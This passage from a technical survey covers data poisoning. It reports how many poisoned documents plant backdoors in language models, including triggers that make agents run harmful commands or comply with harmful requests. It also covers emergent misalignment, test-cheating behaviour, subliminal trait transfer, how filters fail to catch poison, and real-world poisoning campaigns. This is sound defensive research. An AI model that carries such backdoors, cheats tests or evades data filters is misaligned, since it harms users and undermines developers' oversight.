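| Error-minimizing noise | 13.2% | 88.6% | 1.3% | 63.4% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 27.1% | 48.2% | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| A different blur for each class | 18.5% | 44.4% | 9.0% | 38.7% |

Adversarial training undoes nearly all the damage from error-minimizing noise but recovers only about half of the clean accuracy after the blur. For blurred CIFAR-10 images, raising the perturbation limit from 8 levels to 16 reduced accuracy from 33% to 19%, although part of this drop may occur because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data.

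Three further tests confirm that the network had learned the filters. Accuracy was 90% when Sadasivan and colleagues blurred all classes with the same filter, so the blur had destroyed little information. When they gave each class its own filter and blurred the test images in the same way, accuracy was 99.9%. Accuracy fell to 2.5%, well below chance, when they blurred the test images of each class with another class's filter. They also prove, for a simple model with two Gaussian classes, that suitable filters lower the clean accuracy of even the best possible classifier for the blurred data.

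The protection depends on altering nearly all of the training images. When 80% of CIFAR-10 was blurred, a network trained on all the images reached 85.6% accuracy, while one trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.3%. The blurred images barely helped, but they did no harm. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a stronger effect for a newer kind of alteration. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91% accuracy, and adding altered images lowered it to 70%. A learner who could recognize the altered images would get higher accuracy by deleting them.

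Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to break their own method. Training with random extra blurs gave 13% accuracy, and learning and reversing the filters during training gave at most 46%. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, succeeded with a simpler countermeasure. They sharpened the blurred images and filtered out some of their frequencies, without knowing the original filters. This produced substantially more accurate networks than adversarial training did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

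Starting from a network pretrained on other images also helps the learner, since it doesn't depend on the altered images for its basic features. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, pretraining raised accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 from 18% to between 42% and 48%. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies vulnerability to pretraining as a general weakness of unlearnable data and proposes alterations that resist it. These alterations kept accuracy near chance even after JPEG compression, except at a setting so strong that it visibly damaged the images.

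*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested alterations of CIFAR-10 against three specialized defences. One reconstructs the images, one detects and cleans the altered ones, and one removes the noise by projection. These defences largely neutralized most earlier methods. The paper's own method, FUSE, produced the lowest accuracy under all three, but CUDA had also withstood every defence its inventors tried.

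### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack disproves a claim of protection in the setting where the attack was tested. Wu and colleagues' attack with rotated signs shows that Neural Cleanse can't be relied on when someone may have tampered with traffic-sign data, even if it works against patches. The same attack may still fail in other settings. Feature collision's success rate, for example, fell from 100% on dogs and fish to 1.33% on networks trained from scratch.

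An attack's failure is much weaker evidence than its success. In another of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, attackers could alter 250 of the 100,000 training images in TinyImageNet. An attack called convex polytope failed in all 25 trials, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. It is even weaker evidence about other attacks. A later variant, bullseye polytope, succeeded in 11 of 25 trials with the same limit on altered images and the same type of network.

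Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Levine and Feizi's certificates provide one, but their CIFAR-10 ensemble tolerated only four altered images at 50% certified accuracy. The smallest attacks that Xu and colleagues report in detail altered 50 images and targeted ordinary networks. For attacks that alter between four and 50 images, these results neither prove safety nor demonstrate a successful attack.

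## Experiments with altered text in language model training

In pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of documents, a language model learns to predict each token from the text before it. Each token is the label in one example and part of the input in the later ones. "The sky is blue" contains three examples: "The" with the label "sky", "The sky" with the label "is", and "The sky is" with the label "blue". Changing "sky" to "sea" alters the label of the first example and the inputs of the other two. An adversary who inserts a document therefore adds hundreds of examples and controls both the inputs and the labels in all of them.

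Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, uses far less data and usually trains on pairs of prompts and responses. The prompt is the input x and the response is the label y, so an adversary can change either one alone.

Corruption of images is usually limited to small additive noise, but such noise has no natural meaning for text. Computers store tokens as numbers, but tokens 4,012 and 4,013 may be unrelated words with nothing halfway between them. Experimenters instead measure corruption by the number of poisoned documents or examples, or by the poisoned share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets that share by tokens rather than documents, so a long manual counts for more than a short post.

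### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually let the adversary poison a fixed fraction of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

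Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

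Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. A limit of 0.1% would have allowed about 155,000 such documents in the largest dataset, over 600 times as many as the adversary needed. Threat models that fix the corrupted fraction assume that an adversary has to write more as the dataset grows. Here a larger dataset gave no extra protection, so a very low corruption rate is not evidence that a model is safe.

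This is consistent with the classification theorems, in which the error shrinks with eta. Those theorems bound average error on clean inputs, and errors on a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text don't affect that average. The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger. Clean documents also don't show what should follow the trigger, which may be why adding more of them made so little difference. The regression example with rare informative inputs has the same structure, since whoever supplies most of the examples at a rare input determines the prediction there.

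Souly and colleagues got similar results for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

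The experiments cover only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also don't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* investigates the separate question of whether an outsider could get 250 documents through a developer's crawling and filtering.

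### Harder behaviours and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make the finished agent run a harmful command, and included the later stages of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a user's computer.

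With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, and a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents. That backdoor barely worked, although it used ten times as many documents as the 250 Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The extra stages of training may explain part of the difference, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

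The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the natural trigger. But Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so they didn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works when the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model remains the larger test of that, and the biggest commercial models have far more parameters.

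The later training hardly affected the backdoor with the natural trigger, whose success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example responses, 91.3% after training on preference data and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Before that training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples had made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

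Both groups used preference data from the same collection. One possible explanation is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the second backdoor but has little to do with running commands. If so, clean training removes a backdoor only when it happens to cover the behaviour that the backdoor triggers.

### When the share matters

In most fine-tuning experiments, whether a model learns a triggered behaviour depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs testing whether a 4-billion-parameter model would learn to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned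 examples succeeded, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a small Gemma model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted behaviour. When 2,500 poisoned examples were mixed with 97,500 clean ones, the rate of planted behaviour was 92% in the only run. But too much clean data can dilute an attack that uses few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, the rate fell once a batch contained fewer than one of them on average. With 1,500, each run's highest rate stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

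The rule does not hold for an attack without a trigger. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a general preference for a person, country or religion. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered, not their number. That makes sense if clean examples mainly affect behavior in situations they resemble. Ordinary prompts and answers counteract a preference that should appear everywhere, but have little effect on the response to a rare trigger.

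### The same responses with different prompts

Researchers can also hold every response fixed and change only the prompts. In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from that study that kept the same insecure responses but changed the prompts to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

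The two datasets have identical labels, so no limit on the size or number of label changes can distinguish the one that caused broad misalignment from the one that didn't. Betley and colleagues argue that the educational prompts give an innocent reason for the insecure code, so the model need not infer bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompts in the educational control dataset had confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it, at least in GPT-4.1. After they trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset, it almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it did so 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded to resemble the dataset's prompts. For GPT-4o, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%.

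The contrast between the datasets also doesn't appear in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), runs on educational prompts had misalignment rates of 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.75% to 5.25% for runs on the original insecure code. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, and the original data produced so little misalignment that the educational prompts had little to prevent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the basic effect in GPT-4o, with an increase of 13 percentage points on its alignment test, but found it inconsistent across open models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model.

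Mixing in harmless data has much the same effect as the educational prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The conversations suppressed misalignment in ordinary answers but left most of it in place in answers that used the template, which is consistent with clean examples mainly affecting similar situations.

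Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the code template was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, two groups used the effect of prompts as a defence. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as replacing each pair (x, y) with (x', y), where x' asks for the unwanted behaviour that y already contains. After training, users prompt the model without that request.

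In one experiment, all the training responses were programs that cheated by working only for the test case in the prompt. Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to write such programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the resulting model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It could still learn from these examples to follow the format and write valid code. The method also reduced flattery of users who were wrong, abusive language, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

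The loss suggests why this works. The loss on a response is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. If a cheating program has a probability of 1% after an ordinary prompt, the loss is 4.6. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7, which leaves much less for training to reduce by making the model cheat in general. The error-minimizing noise that makes images unlearnable works similarly, but in that case the network fails to learn what is useful.

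In line with this explanation, instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more were generally better at preventing the behaviour later. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow instructions, so there was nothing to compare.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), used the method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example nearly eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but the model still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour didn't have this effect.

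Another experiment tested the method on a backdoor, using 6,000 insecure examples that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones that didn't. An instruction describing an assistant that turns malicious when it sees "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. The defender didn't have to know the trigger or which examples contained it, but did have to guess the kind of attack.

That is a serious limitation against an adversary, who has no reason to reveal the behaviour. The effect of the wording can also be hard to predict. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

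The added instruction can itself become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, and inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this almost completely suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. With the instruction, the models gave Hitler as their name nearly every time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes brought the persona back.

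*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow these accidental triggers. It adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour and gives the clean examples various other prompts, including some that give the opposite instruction. This requires sorting the examples first, which is the hard part if an adversary has hidden the unwanted behaviour.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

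In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction, such as to love cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

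Tan and colleagues reproduced this with owls. After training on about 30,000 lists, GPT-4.1 named the owl 25% of the time, up from 10%.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model for a trait to transfer. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4o showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait shifts a model's choice of numbers in a way that depends on its weights, so only a student with nearly the same weights would acquire the same trait from that shift. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

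Nief and colleagues found further conditions for subliminal learning. They mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction placed before each conversation. In one case, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instruction used in training but 12.9% without it. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

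*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of traits other than a favourite animal, namely a backdoor, a tendency to cheat in software tasks, and an ability to predict the outputs of a small random network. These results also depended on the exact set-up.

Filtering this data by content is difficult because no single example is wrong. Suppose a teacher model ends 11% of its numbers with a 7 instead of 10%. Nobody could notice this in one list, but 10,000 lists of ten numbers would contain about 11,000 such endings instead of 10,000, a difference far larger than the standard deviation of about 95. A defender with comparable clean lists could detect the difference, but couldn't tell from it which trait the data carries. If traits could pass only between models that share a base model, knowing which model produced the data would be more useful.

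Draganov and colleagues found that data written by one model gave a hidden preference to models from other families. The data was ordinary instruction data with short answers, and filters had removed visible references to the target. After training on it, Llama and Qwen models named Ronald Reagan as their favourite in 74% and 96% of tests, compared with 0% after training on clean data. The rate for a newer Gemma model was only 6%. The researchers suspect that models from different companies learn some of the same associations between wording and subject during pretraining, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

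### Defences without guarantees

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 treatments of the data, including random deletion as a control. Some used information that no real defender would have. One filter was a language model that had been given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked, and another was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poisoned data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the treated data.

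| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter with a matching clean dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model filter that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned samples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model paraphrases every response | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

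The word-frequency and language-model filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data, although they caught every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Paraphrasing worked better, cutting the attack's average success rate from 60% to 33%. The increase for the United Kingdom may be chance, since each figure comes from about 50 questions. For the larger GPT-4.1, the average fell only from 57% to 39%.

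These tests favour the attacker in one respect, because every example in the main datasets carried the hidden preference. This attack depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, so a developer who mixes data from several sources would probably see a weaker effect. Mixing data would do little against a triggered backdoor that needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

Questioning the model after training is another option. Direct questions revealed something odd in every test of the plain attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. They were much less effective when the model showed the preference only after a trigger.

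None of these defences gives a guarantee, and neither does inoculation. Ghitu and Wicker's voting ensemble gives one, but for most outputs it covers only nine changes to the data used after pretraining. In *Homeopathic Learning*, it took about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 400 were too few. A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover many times more than nine changes.

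A partition certificate would be impractical for pretraining. Its radius is at most half the number of models, so covering 250 documents takes at least 500 models. If those models split the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, instead of one with 13 billion.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on what an agent can do, such as running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls can stop a harmful command even if nobody has found the poisoned documents, but they do not prevent a model from giving slanted answers.

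## Data tampering observed outside the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers put altered examples directly into the training set, but an outsider must first find a way to get them in. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes in three grades. A measured opportunity means someone has calculated how much of a real dataset an outsider could have altered. A documented attempt means people did plant or alter data. A documented effect means a primary source links altered training data to changed behaviour in a deployed model.

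### Buying a share of a web dataset

Many image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from the original sites. If a site's domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what later downloaders receive.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. At 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them would have cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is at least 40,000 images. Even new datasets were vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, or about 700,000 images, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some domains had already lapsed.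 Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the damage by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in a local copy of LAION-400M and training a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Even if the classification theorems applied to this model, their limit of 2 eta on average error would not rule out the attack, because misclassifying one picture hardly changes the average error.

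An adversary who buys lapsed domains can replace the images hosted on them but can't change the captions. Its power lies somewhere between that of a nasty adversary and that of a malicious one. It has less choice than a nasty adversary over which examples to corrupt, because it can only reach those on lapsed domains. But it can read the whole list of examples before deciding which domains to buy, whereas a malicious adversary never sees the later examples.

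An attacker could tamper with Wikipedia in a similar way. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a false edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy even after editors revert it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an adversary could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% of articles across other languages. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figures well below these estimates.

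They also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison data, by searching for sites where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one match among the domains with more than ten images. It belonged to a domain reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement, apparently without intending to poison the data. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M, but the latest copy they checked dates from August 2022.

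The maintainers of six datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints of the original image files. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. With this check on, an adversary who buys a domain can delete examples but can no longer replace them. In 2023, however, 2.9 million of the Conceptual Captions images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so the check would discard the other 1.8 million. Most of those were probably harmless, because site owners often resize or re-encode pictures. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

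### False reports to a spam filter

Spam filters learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts succeeded.

False reports to a spam filter are the closest match to a standard threat model, label-only noise, because the messages are real and only the labels are false. If the filter trains only on messages that users report, however, each false report also adds an example. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that an adversary with access to 1% of the training messages could make another filter, SpamBayes, useless.

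Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, comparing each new filter with the previous one, and testing it on a curated set of messages before launch. The first measure matters for the theorems because they assume a small eta, which a public feedback button doesn't ensure. A limit per account keeps eta small as long as the adversary can't get many accounts, but Bursztein notes that black markets routinely sell them.

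### Pictures altered to mislead image generators

Some artists don't want companies to train image generators on their work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed *Nightshade*, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them, so that a generator trained on the pictures learns to match words with the wrong images. A request for a dog might produce a cat.

The method resembles feature collision. The tool slightly alters a real picture of a dog to give it the features of a cat, and leaves its accurate caption unchanged. Shan and colleagues tested this on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing ones with 100,000 more. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 altered pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. A cruder attack, which pairs cat pictures with dog captions, needed 500 to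 1,000.

So few tampered pictures are enough because most concepts are linked to only a tiny share of the images, even in a huge dataset. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.04% of the images.

Misleading the generator trained from scratch took a number of altered pictures that grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of it. By contrast, planting a rare trigger in a language model took a nearly constant number of documents, probably because clean text hardly competes with the trigger. The update to the existing generators contained few clean pictures of any one concept to compete with the altered ones. That may explain why about 100 altered pictures could mislead these generators, even though they had already been trained on nearly a million related pictures per concept.

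Later work casts doubt on how long such protection lasts. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a network called LightShed to pictures altered by Nightshade. The network estimates the added pattern, flags the picture and subtracts the estimate. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tests Glaze, a related tool meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. After the main tests, Glaze's makers released a version with more visible alterations, but it protected a cartoonist's pictures no better. This result doesn't carry over directly to Nightshade, because Glaze has to protect most of the 10 to 20 pictures that a copier uses, while Nightshade succeeds if enough altered pictures get through a company's filters.

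*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) lists software like Nightshade among earlier efforts to foil AI models, so Nightshade counts as an attempt to tamper with data outside the laboratory. But its success rates come from generators that Shan and colleagues poisoned themselves.

### Text written for AI crawlers

Landymore mainly describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to feed AI crawlers a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Its organizers, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It is unclear how many sites have joined or whether AI companies can easily filter out the code.

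A Reddit group called r/poisonai invents news stories for AI models to pick up. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known success came in June, when the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary with the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire.

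Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers have been spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence AI answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether this is poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective.

Governments face similar accusations. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a warning from the commander of Ukraine's drone forces that Russia is flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles. This is an allegation by one side in a war, and the figure of millions is not a measured count.

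### Learned or looked up

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. A false page can then change the answer without having been in the training data, so guarantees about training sets don't apply.

The rabies story almost certainly reached users this way. The summary dated the death to June 7, and Dellinger (2026) reported the error on June 25 in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and any of these companies is very unlikely to have trained a model on the story and put it into service within 18 days. Dellinger also attributes part of the error to the AI drawing false connections between sources. The case documents an effect on an answer but does not show that the story changed what a model had learned.

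In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. But the Pravda network, a covert operation, supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Most came from Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The share didn't rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. Citations can't show whether the network's articles had influenced the models during training.

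In a narrower test, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites much more often, in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). The questions covered topics that mainstream news rarely reports on, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. When few honest sources exist, a handful of false ones can dominate, much as a few false examples can determine a regression's prediction at a rare input. Gaps in coverage can't be the whole explanation, however, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics.

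### Why an effect on training is hard to prove

None of these cases shows that altered training data changed a deployed model. Proving that would require evidence that the altered examples got through the developer's filters, that the model misbehaves even when it isn't searching the web, and that it would have behaved differently without those examples.

Outsiders can sometimes test the second point, but they rarely have the data to check the first. Checking the third may require retraining the model. According to Shan and colleagues, training the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, took 150,000 GPU-hours and cost $600,000. Souly's group could make such comparisons because it trained its own language models for the purpose.

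Ordinary changes to images on the web make deliberate tampering harder to detect. By the measure Carlini and colleagues used, 183 million images in LAION-400M, nearly half the dataset, had changed at least slightly between its release and August 2022. A search for tampering has to find a few thousand tampered images among these.

Companies that find an effect have reasons not to disclose it. Bursztein advises giving attackers as little feedback as possible, and spammers would have learned what to repeat from public confirmation that a campaign had shifted Gmail's filter. The lack of a confirmed effect in these cases is therefore weak evidence that the attempts failed.

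### How the cases compare with the theorems

| Case | Grade | Alteration | Closest threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains | Opportunity | Picture replaced, caption kept | Between malicious and nasty noise, inputs only |
| Copies of Wikipedia | Opportunity | Text replaced in existing articles | Nasty noise, limited to edits that last long enough |
| Reports to Gmail | Attempt | Wrong labels | Label-only noise |
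| Nightshade | Attempt | Slightly altered pictures inserted, captions accurate | Clean-label insertion |
| Poison Fountain | Attempt | Faulty code inserted | Oblivious insertion |
| r/poisonai | Attempt, with an effect on a search summary | False stories inserted | Oblivious insertion |
| Peptide sellers | Attempt | Promotional posts inserted | Oblivious insertion |
| Russian articles | Attempt, alleged by Ukraine | False articles inserted | Oblivious insertion |

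Five of the eight cases involve insertion, two involve replacement, and one involves labels alone. At least six include wrong labels, if these include captions that no longer fit their pictures and the false next words in a false text. None uses a rotation, a warp or a blur. The sample is small and skewed towards publicly announced campaigns, so these counts don't show how common each alteration is.

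People who post text for crawlers to collect usually don't know what else a developer will gather, so they are oblivious adversaries, the weaker kind in theory. But a campaign can publish thousands of pages, and robustness certificates for language models cover only about nine changes.

Only Nightshade resembles additive label distortion. An image generator takes a caption as input and produces a picture, so the picture is the label, and Nightshade adds a small error to it. That error is limited by how visible it is to people, but most generators learn to produce an image's features and then convert them to pixels. In those features, the error is about as large as the difference between a dog and a cat. A theorem whose guarantee grows with theta would have to use the error's size in the features.
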